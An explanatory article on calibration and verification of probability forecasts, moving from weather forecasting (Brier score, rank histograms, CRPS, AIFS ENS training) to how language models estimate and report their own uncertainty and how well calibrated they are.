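Murphy and Winkler concluded in 1977 that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities, based on routine rain forecasts and experiments with temperature. The rain forecasts were already reliable a decade earlier, according to nationwide US Weather Bureau data from April 1967 to March 1968 that Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce. The stated probability differed from the observed frequency by an average of three percentage points for the first period after each forecast and five points for the third. Each calibration curve was based on more than 16,800 forecasts, and the curves showed only a quarter of the data.

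Forecasters could also distinguish between places a few miles apart. In a summer experiment in Rapid City, South Dakota, nine forecasters made 222 sets of forecasts (Murphy and Winkler, 1977, *Experimental Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts for a Forecast Area*). The average probability of rain they gave ranged from 8% at the airport to 21% at one site in the Black Hills, and the forecasts were again "quite reliable and accurate".

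*Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, a later analysis by the same two researchers, found that the national rain forecasts were relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in resolution. Few other professions are nearly as well calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people in most other studies were overconfident. When asked for ranges that should miss the true value only 2% of the time, they gave ranges that missed it 20 to 50% of the time.

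Murphy's explanation was partly that the forecasters had several years' practice with probabilities, and partly that they were making real forecasts on the job. The job also suited learning because outcomes came quickly and the service scored the forecasts. The scoring continued, and in *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary*, Cooley, Zbar and colleagues found that both rain and temperature forecasts improved gradually between 1973 and 1978.

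Experiments support the idea that feedback improves calibration. In a 1958 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 14 people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and gave their confidence each time. After each of five sessions, the researchers showed them their calibration curves. Their average calibration error fell by 48%, while that of six people who didn't see theirs rose by 36%. In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran 11 sessions of 200 judgements each and found that nearly all the learning came after the first round of feedback. But the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others. Good calibration on rain forecasts is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on other tasks.

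Feedback should help in theory as well. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that someone who learns every outcome before making the next forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect calibration only if they regard the events as independent. Forecasts that all depend on the same unchecked assumption could all be wrong together.

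Doctors who lead clinical trials work under much worse conditions, since they may wait years for an outcome and see only a few in a career. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that they gave their trials an average 72% chance of closing on time, but only 13% of the trials did. Their Brier score on this question was 0.52, compared with 0.14 for forecasting the base rate and 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

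When forecasting whether a trial would achieve its main result, the same doctors scored 0.25, no better than if they had given every trial a 50% chance. They could still tell promising trials from unpromising ones moderately well. If one picked a successful trial and an unsuccessful one at random, there was roughly a 77% chance that the doctors had given the successful one the higher probability. This figure is called the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and guessing would give 50%. It depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so changing the probabilities without changing their order doesn't affect it.

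### Checking a whole ensemble

The tools so far apply to events that either happen or don't. An ensemble also forecasts quantities such as temperature, and verifying those forecasts means checking the whole range of values its members predict.

A rank histogram extends the idea of reliability to quantities such as temperature, as *On the generation of probabilistic forecasts from deterministic models* (2018) explains. Forecasters sort the ensemble members from lowest to highest and note where the observation falls among them. Three members forecasting 18, 20 and 25°C create four slots: below 18°C, 18 to 20°C, 20 to 25°C, and above 25°C. An observation of 21°C falls in the third. Forecasters repeat this for many days and count how often the observation falls in each slot.

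The observation behaves like one more member of an ideal ensemble, so it should fall in each slot equally often and the histogram should be flat. An underdispersed ensemble gives a U-shaped histogram, and an overdispersed one gives a histogram that peaks in the middle. A slope means the members are generally too warm or too cold. With 50 members there are 51 slots, and the observation should fall outside the ensemble about 4% of the time (2/51).

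The comparison of spread with error, which the builders of ensembles rely on, needs many days as well. On the day in the example, the ensemble mean was 21°C and so was the observation. The error was zero and the spread, as a standard deviation, was 3.6°C, but nobody should conclude from one lucky day that the spread was too large. Over many days, one averages the squared error of the mean and compares it with the average variance of the members, multiplied by 1 + 1/M to allow, as before, for the limited number of members, M. (The variance here is the usual sample variance, which divides by M − 1.)

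Even if these averages agree, the spread may be useless from day to day, because an ensemble with the same spread every day could also pass this test. A better test is to sort the days by spread and check whether the error is larger on days when the members disagree more. If it isn't, users would do just as well with the same margin of error every day.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, combines all of this in one number. For any temperature, an ensemble gives a probability that the day will be no warmer than that. The CRPS takes the squared error of this probability, as in the Brier score, and adds it up over every possible temperature:

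| Temperatures | Share of members at or below | Correct answer | Squared error × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20°C | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 × 2 = 0.22 |
| 20 to 21°C | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 × 1 = 0.44 |
| 21 to 25°C | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 × 4 = 0.44 |

Before rounding, these add up to 1.11°C. There is also a shortcut:

CRPS = average distance from members to observation − ½ × average distance between members

The members are 3, 1 and 4 degrees from the observation, an average of 2.67. The average distance between members, counting every ordered pair and each member paired with itself, is 3.11. Subtracting half of that, 1.56, from 2.67 again gives 1.11. For a single forecast, the distance between members is zero, so the CRPS is the size of the error.

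Members of 20, 21 and 22°C would have had the same mean and a much better score of 0.22. But if the temperature had reached 28°C, this narrower ensemble would have scored 6.56, worse than the wider ensemble's 5.44. Because the Brier score is proper at every temperature, the CRPS is proper too, so forecasters can't expect to gain by giving a narrower or wider range than they believe.

### Ways to be misled

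In 2001 the meteorologist Thomas Hamill warned that a flat rank histogram does not prove an ensemble reliable, because different errors can cancel. Suppose that an ensemble of four members is too warm in summer and too cold in winter:

| Position of the observation | Lowest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 summer days | 36 | 28 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| 100 winter days | 4 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 36 |
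| All 200 days | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The combined histogram is perfectly flat even though the ensemble is wrong in both seasons, so the problem shows up only if someone splits the data by season.

Pooling forecasts from places with different climates can make them look skilful when they aren't. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 70% in another, and a forecaster simply gives each town its base rate every day. The forecaster has no skill in either town. But over both towns together, the base rate is 40%, the uncertainty is 0.24 and the Brier score is 0.15, so the skill score is 37.5%. All of that comes from knowing that one town is wetter. The international WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research recommends dividing the data into similar cases, provided each group is still large enough to give trustworthy results. Bickel and colleagues divided theirs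 into nine climate regions and two seasons.

People tend to look at forecasts most closely after a disaster, which creates what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If a storm strikes on one day in 100, one forecaster might give it a 1% chance every day and another 100%. On the day of the storm, the second has a perfect Brier score of 0 and the first scores 0.98. Over all 100 days, the first averages about 0.01 and the second 0.99. An inquiry that looks only at the day of the storm will therefore praise the forecaster who predicted a storm every day. Using a proper score doesn't prevent this if the judges choose the days by their outcomes. Judges who care mainly about high winds can instead include every day and give high wind thresholds more weight when calculating the CRPS.

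Calibration is hard to judge from a small sample. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% on ten independent occasions has only a 27% chance of seeing the event exactly seven times. The observed frequency has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so points on a reliability diagram can scatter widely by chance. With 1,000 forecasts, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

That calculation assumes independent outcomes, but weather outcomes are rarely independent. If one storm soaks 50 rain gauges, the 50 observations are closer to one test than to 50. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) discusses the concern that this dependence makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow.

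Finally, the forecaster and the person checking the forecast have to define the event the same way. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a year of forecasts from Hartford, about 3,000 each for six-hour and twelve-hour periods, in which it wasn't clear whether a trace of rain, too little to measure, counted as rain. If traces counted, the six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated, but the twelve-hour probabilities were too low. If traces didn't count, the twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated, but the six-hour probabilities were too high. The assessment of the forecasters therefore depended on a definition that nobody had settled in advance.

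### Expected calibration error

AI researchers often measure calibration with a different number, the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a system's answers into groups by confidence, often in steps of ten percentage points, and calculate

ECE = average of |confidence − accuracy|

where each group counts in proportion to its number of answers. The idea is older than modern AI. Two psychologists, Adams and Adams, used the same formula in 1961 and called it the "mean absolute discrepancy score". The Weather Bureau's average gap of three percentage points is a measure of much the same kind.

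ECE does not measure resolution. A system that answers 70% of questions correctly and attaches 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help anyone decide which answers to check. Suppose a second system is also right 70% of the time, but gives 95% confidence to half its answers, of which 90% are right, and 55% to the other half, of which 50% are right. Its ECE is worse, at 0.05, yet most people would prefer it because its confidence shows where mistakes are more likely. It also has the better Brier score, 0.17 compared with 0.21 for the first system. ECE is not a proper score, and a developer who tried only to minimise it could succeed by making the system less informative.

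The result also depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries between groups. Suppose that a system gives 62% confidence to 50 answers, of which 80% are right, and 68% confidence to another 50, of which 50% are right. With groups ten points wide, all 100 answers fall into one group, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 65%, so the ECE is zero. With groups five points wide, the two sets of answers fall into separate groups, each with an 18-point gap between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.18.

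Murphy's reliability term has the same weakness once forecasts with different probabilities share a group. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, the reliability of one set of forecasts was 0.0043 with groups one percentage point wide and 0.0015 with groups five points wide. The Brier score needs no groups, which is one reason to report it first. For the diagram, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* recommends a method that chooses the groups from the data. The method sorts the forecasts by probability and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the forecast rises, so two researchers with the same data get the same diagram.

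Narrow groups again leave too few answers in each group. If every group contains 20 answers at 70% confidence, a perfectly calibrated system will have an average ECE of about 0.08 from chance alone, because ECE counts the size of each gap but not its direction, so errors in different groups don't cancel. A difference in ECE between two systems tested on a few hundred questions can easily be due to chance.

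Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed out in 1976 that none of the calibration measures of their time distinguished overconfidence from underconfidence. ECE doesn't either, so a user who learns only that a system has an ECE of 0.10 doesn't know whether to trust its answers more or less than its stated confidence suggests.

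## How AI systems estimate their own uncertainty

A researcher needs a probability for each of a language model's answers to score them the way a weather service scores its forecasts. It can come from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, from a number the model gives when asked, from agreement among the model's repeated answers to the same question, or from agreement among different models. These sources differ in how much computation they require, who has access to them, and how closely they resemble a weather ensemble.

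### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" where the answer goes. If they are 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the model's answer is A, with 70% confidence. A single run gives the whole distribution, so this is closer to Epstein's method of computing a distribution directly than to an ensemble.

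*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested these probabilities in six open models, on questions from 57 subjects. It compared each model's "base" version, which has only learned to predict text, with its "instruction-tuned" version, which has had further training to follow requests and is the one people use. The expected calibration error (ECE), calculated over all four options of every question, was 0.04 to 0.10 for the base versions and 0.11 to 0.42 for the tuned versions in their usual chat format, although the tuned versions answered more questions correctly. Most of the increase in error came from the further training, possibly because it tends to reward confident answers.

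Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the answer is a sentence. If asked when Lorenz published his paper, a model might begin with "1963", "In" or "Lorenz", and the probability is divided among these openings even if they all lead to the same date. One way to avoid this is to use a measure called P(True), in which the researcher shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

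Both methods need access that many users lack. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, note that companies often restrict token probabilities in their commercial services. Even with access, small technical choices can affect the results. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that changing how the probabilities of the valid answers were rescaled shifted expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.15, more than the difference between many models.

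### Stated confidence

Anyone can ask a chatbot to rate its confidence in an answer. This works with every model and adds only a few words to the response. The chatbot's number, like the subjective judgements of American forecasters in 1965, comes without a calculation that anyone can inspect, but those forecasters soon learned how their numbers compared with the actual weather.

Stated confidence tends to cluster on a few high values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten responses per question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones.

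Small models can be very overconfident. Karmakar and Chatterjee gave five of them hard questions with ten options, and the models answered 16 to 29% correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities for the same questions, so the token probabilities reflected uncertainty that was missing from the models' text.

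A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model for its confidence as a percentage. The average was 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. Because the apparent source doesn't affect whether the answer is right, the researchers suggest presenting the answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This improved calibration in all six models, though only slightly in one.

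### Agreement among repeated answers

The closest equivalent to running a weather ensemble is asking a model the same question many times. Each run can take a different route to an answer because the software picks tokens at random. The share of runs that give the most common answer is used as the confidence estimate, just as a forecaster counts the ensemble members that predict rain. If 31 of 50 runs answer "B", the confidence estimate is 62%.

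Answers in free text need sorting first. Suppose that ten runs answer the question of which American city first received rain probabilities. Seven give some version of "Hartford", such as "It was Hartford, Connecticut", two name Los Angeles, and one names San Francisco. A second program, which judges whether two answers imply each other, puts them into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The researcher then calculates

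semantic entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over the groups)

where p is each group's share of the answers. Here it is 0.80. It would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing, and 2.30 if they all meant different things. Without the grouping, seven ways of writing "Hartford" would look like disagreement.

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) traces the semantic entropy method to work by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023, which Farquhar and colleagues extended in 2024 to detect made-up facts. It puts the extra computing at five to ten times that of a single answer. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the standard calculation underestimates the true semantic entropy when the number of runs is small, which makes the model look more certain than it is. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time will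 be missing from about 60% of sets of ten runs, much as a small weather ensemble often has no member that predicts the storm.

A bigger problem is that sampling varies the path to an answer but not what the AI model has learned. It is like a weather ensemble whose members share the same starting state and the same forecast model, and differ only in the random numbers used during the run. If the AI model learned a firm mistake in training, all 50 runs can repeat it.

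*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model's repeated answers agree but are wrong. In a graduate course, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, for a total of 265,000. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. The larger model was no more accurate overall, so it was more underdispersed. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though they had written their own prompts.

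GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a few of the questions may have wrong answer keys. But Ding found a similar pattern in a small check of newer Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

Changing the question can reveal uncertainty that repeated sampling misses. When Ding shuffled the order of the four options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions. Some of its apparent confidence came from a preference for certain positions in the list. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models whether portraits were real, using the setting that makes answers most repeatable. They ran the test six times with different labelled examples at the start. On average, about a quarter of a model's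 answers changed at least once, although ordinary variation between runs explains part of this.

These changes act as perturbations to the starting state, and they need the same care. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction in a prompt away from the text it applied to, small models' accuracy on two simple classification tasks fell by 6 to 47 percentage points. An ensemble that included such prompts would have plenty of spread, but many of its members would be inaccurate. Weather centres can calculate which perturbations will grow, whereas prompt writers mostly have to find useful ones by trial and error.

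### How much more samples help

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured what each extra sample adds. They used three mid-sized open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on 17 sets of questions. Their combined score is half the agreement plus half the average confidence stated in the samples that gave the majority answer:

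combined score = ½ × agreement + ½ × average stated confidence

The table gives the area under the ROC curve in per cent, so guessing would score 50.

| Subjects | Signal | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 71.3 | 73.4 | 79.7 | 81.4 |
| | Agreement | – | 70.6 | 76.1 | 79.4 |
| | Combined | – | 84.2 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| Science | Stated confidence | 73.8 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
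| | Agreement | – | 66.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| | Combined | – | 80.2 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Humanities | Stated confidence | 68.5 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| | Agreement | – | 63.3 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| | Combined | – | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.0 |

In all three groups, the combined score with two samples did better than either signal alone with eight. With two samples, agreement can only be 50% or 100%, so it sorts questions very coarsely, and stated confidence can then rank questions that have the same level of agreement. The two signals must also fail on partly different questions, because otherwise adding them would help little. Samples beyond the second bring only small gains, especially outside mathematics. The figures measure only ranking, so a combined score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of such answers are right.

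### Agreement among different models

Researchers used ensembles of neural networks long before chatbots. In 2017 Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced "deep ensembles", in which they trained several copies of a network from different random starting values and averaged their predictions. Each copy learned something slightly different, so the copies could disagree in ways that repeated runs of one network could not. Training a large language model several times is very expensive, so people usually put the same question to models from different companies. This is similar to pooling the ensembles of several weather centres, and both methods work better when the errors are more independent.

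If N members have errors of the same average size, with mean square σ², and the correlation between any two is r, the mean squared error of their average is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

With independent errors it would be σ²/N. The correlated group therefore does as well as a smaller number of independent members, called its effective number:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Members | r = 0.1 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.77 |
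|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Fifty members with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two, and adding more can never take the number above 1/r.

An ideal weather ensemble does no better. Averaging 50 of its members only about halves the expected squared error of a single one. The correlation between members' errors is exactly 0.5, because every error includes the same chance departure of the real weather from the centre of the distribution. A low effective number limits the gain from averaging, but an ensemble can still give good probabilities if its members differ from one another as much as they differ from the truth. Language models often fail that condition by agreeing on a wrong answer.

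In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single model, and on a second set of questions it was 6.5 points worse than the best model. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas Kohli calculated that nine independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimity was therefore informative, but treating it as near certainty would have been overconfident.

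Better models do not seem to make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

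Mistakes in an answer key can exaggerate the correlation between models' errors, because correct answers from several models are marked wrong together. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found an error correlation of 0.43 among models from six companies, which fell to 0.21 under provisional corrected scoring. Models that forecast the same world events are also scored against the same outcomes, which may partly explain the average correlation of 0.77 among three models' errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026).

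Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. If two models accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) applied this formula to 15 open models, taking the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, this would lower the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Cutting each error rate to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower it to 6.8%. The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. By one method, shared errors were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and by another, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. A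 more accurate second model is therefore usually a better choice than one that is only different.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. A researcher asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because this looks the same as a confident right answer.

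### How well calibrated current models are

Developers publish little about how their models estimate their own uncertainty. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) lists reports on major models since GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and finds no calibration figures in any of them. Most of the evidence comes from outside tests of models' stated confidence.

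In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, which were kept private so that no model could have learned the answers. A quarter of the questions concern physical situations, a quarter need precise arithmetic, a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and the rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times.

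Someone who guesses randomly among four options and states 25% confidence each time can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. The paper concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but this relies on a difference too small to show in scores rounded to three decimal places. The wider point that accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration is better supported, because several models with reasonable accuracy still scored worse than calibrated guessing.

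The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it helps to compare each score with the score from always stating the same confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by always stating 82.7%. Its skill, the percentage by which its actual score improved on that, was 28%. The one person who took the test, with internet access and a minute per question, was right only 70.5% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.105, a skill of about 50%. This person was better than Gemini at knowing which answers to doubt, though one person's result is weak evidence about people in general.

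In September 2026 Sánchez audited six leading models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, asking each question three times. In one condition the models received only the relevant documents, and in the other they had to search a whole folder. The table covers answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more.

| Model | Documents | Answers | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
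| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole folder | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Whole folder | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, all its answers fell into this group, so its confidence was too high and nearly useless for deciding which answers to check. Claude Fable 5 was closer to calibrated in this group, but when it stated 80 to 89% confidence, it was right only about 65% of the time.

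Repeats of a question are not independent tests. With 41 questions, the standard error of GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy is about six points, so its 16-point gap is probably real but could be much smaller. The marking program also rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", which makes the models look more overconfident than they were.

The same model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. In the portrait test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points too low. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a more powerful version, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on 87 open conjectures in geometry. On average, it gave itself a 62% chance of settling each conjecture, but it settled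 only nine (10%). Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Stating 10% every time would have scored 0.09.

Part of the reason is that the model chose the problems itself, picking those it judged it had at least an even chance of solving. Such a list will tend to include problems whose difficulty the model underestimated. Its ranking was still useful, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave 75% or more and only 5 of the other 70.

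Difficulty explains much of the variation in calibration between tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 somewhat older models. Their average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changed less with difficulty than their accuracy did.

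One of their tests resembles a weather forecast. The model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and estimates the probability that the prediction is within a certain number of years. Life tables supply the true probability. For a margin of one year, the models' average estimate was 34%, while the true probability was about 10%. Over all margins, though, the reasoning models did well, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the other models.

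Results for the newest models are encouraging but scattered. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, GPT-6 Astra stated at least 90% confidence in 45% of its runs and was right in 98.9% of those. Claude Opus 5.5 was that confident in only 1.9% of its runs and was right in all of those. When it stated less than 70% confidence, it was right 79% of the time, so it was underconfident in those runs. On text-labelling tasks, *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports median expected calibration errors of 0.07 to 0.08 for three recent Claude models and above 0.157 for each of the 16 other language models it tested.

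On some tasks, a model's stated confidence is still almost unrelated to whether its answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found a correlation between confidence and correctness of only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stated confidence was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

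### Which signal to use

For most people, the most usable signal is stated confidence combined with agreement between two or more samples. It needs no special access, and using two samples roughly doubles the cost of an answer. Del and colleagues provide the best evidence for it, and Ding's comparison on 50 science questions with GPT-4.1 mini adds some support. In that comparison, no single signal clearly ranked the answers best, but combining agreement, stated confidence and P(True) gave an expected calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.30 to 0.39 for each alone. Neither study tested the newest commercial models, whose stated confidence may be more reliable on its own.

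Drawing more samples is worthwhile mainly when a mistake would be serious, and drawing the same number for every question wastes computation. In Ding's data, stopping once the samples had reached a consensus gave the same accuracy with an average of 20 samples instead of 50. Semantic entropy is worth the extra computation when the answers are free text and no simple rule can tell which ones match. A second model is most useful when it is at least as accurate as the first, and its agreement should raise confidence only modestly.

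Someone who runs an open model can also get token probabilities with almost no extra computation. These probabilities are most trustworthy in the base version, so one option is to use the tuned version to write the answer and the base version to calculate the probability. None of these studies tested that arrangement on a large commercial model.

All these signals are better at ranking answers than at giving probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was almost exactly right for portraits but 16 points too high for financial documents, so a user has to check a sample of answers from the same task before assuming that answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

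## Training models to give honest probabilities

A user who learns that a model is overconfident can only discount its stated confidence, but a developer can change how the model is trained. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to improve a score. The choice of score largely determines whether the model's uncertainty is meaningful. ECMWF had to change the score for its machine-learned weather models, and researchers are now trying much the same fix on language models.

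### How squared error shrinks the spread

The first machine-learned weather models were trained to minimise the squared error of a single forecast. Suppose a cold front is equally likely to arrive just before or just after noon, so the noon temperature will be either 10°C or 20°C. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 15°C, a temperature that will not occur. Similarly, if a storm could be in either of two places, these models show a weak blur over both, because a sharp storm in the wrong place would count as two errors, one where the model put it and one where it really was.

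*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) shows that the maps from such a model lose more detail the further ahead it forecasts. It also reports that ensembles of several such models tend to have too little spread. If every member moves towards the same average, the members can't differ much.

### Training on two members at once

AIFS ENS, the ensemble version of ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, became operational on 1 July 2025. Its network takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and produces the state six hours ahead. It repeats this with its own output as input until the forecast covers 15 days. At every step, the software feeds random numbers into the middle of the network. Each ensemble member gets different random numbers, so members can differ even if they start from the same state.

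The random numbers have no meaning to begin with. The network learns to turn them into realistic differences by practising on past weather. In each practice run, two members start from the same past state with different random numbers, and the computer compares both with what happened next. For a recorded value y and members x₁ and x₂, the score is essentially

score = ½ × (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½ × |x₁ − x₂|

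This is a "fair" version of the CRPS. The ordinary CRPS averages the distances between members, including each member's distance from itself, which is always zero. With two members, these zeros halve the credit for spread, which would favour an underdispersed model.

The fair score is zero if the recorded value lies between the two members, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer one. The network can't guarantee a zero by making one member very cold and the other very hot, because both members come from the same network and their random numbers are independent. If it scatters its members too widely, both will often land far from the recorded value on the same side. The table shows this for the cold front.

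| Noon temperature in each member | Average squared error | Average two-member score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 15°C | 25 | 5.0 |
| Always 20°C | 50 | 5.0 |
| 10°C or 20°C at random | 50 | 2.5 |
| 0°C or 30°C at random | 250 | 7.5 |

Squared error favours the constant 15°C. The two-member score favours the third row, where the members behave like the real weather.

If one member matches the recorded value exactly, the fair score is the same wherever the other member is. Because of this flaw, ECMWF trained the first version of AIFS ENS on a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS, which it calls "almost fair".

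Google DeepMind's GenCast produces its variety of forecasts by a different method, diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and refines it into a forecast through many small corrections. It learns to do this by recovering real weather states to which its developers have added varying amounts of noise. Like CRPS training, diffusion keeps realistic detail that blurred forecasts lose. But a diffusion model has to run its network many times for each forecast step, while AIFS ENS runs its network once (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). ECMWF's tests also found the CRPS-trained model more accurate than diffusion models. NVIDIA has since adopted CRPS training for FourCastNet 3, and Google DeepMind has adopted it for a newer model, FGN.

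### Better scores, but too much spread

In a comparison covering a year from March 2024, Lang and Magnusson found that AIFS ENS improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by up to 25% for conditions above the surface. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, put the typical reduction in error at 5 to 15%. For rain it was about 10%, which is equivalent to forecasting half a day to a day further ahead with the same accuracy.

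When Lang and Magnusson checked both ensembles against weather stations, the physics-based one was still better at forecasting wind speed 10 metres above the ground. In October 2025, ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee noted that AIFS was ahead on 10-metre wind, especially over Europe. The committee didn't specify whether it meant the ensemble or the single forecast, so the two findings may not conflict.

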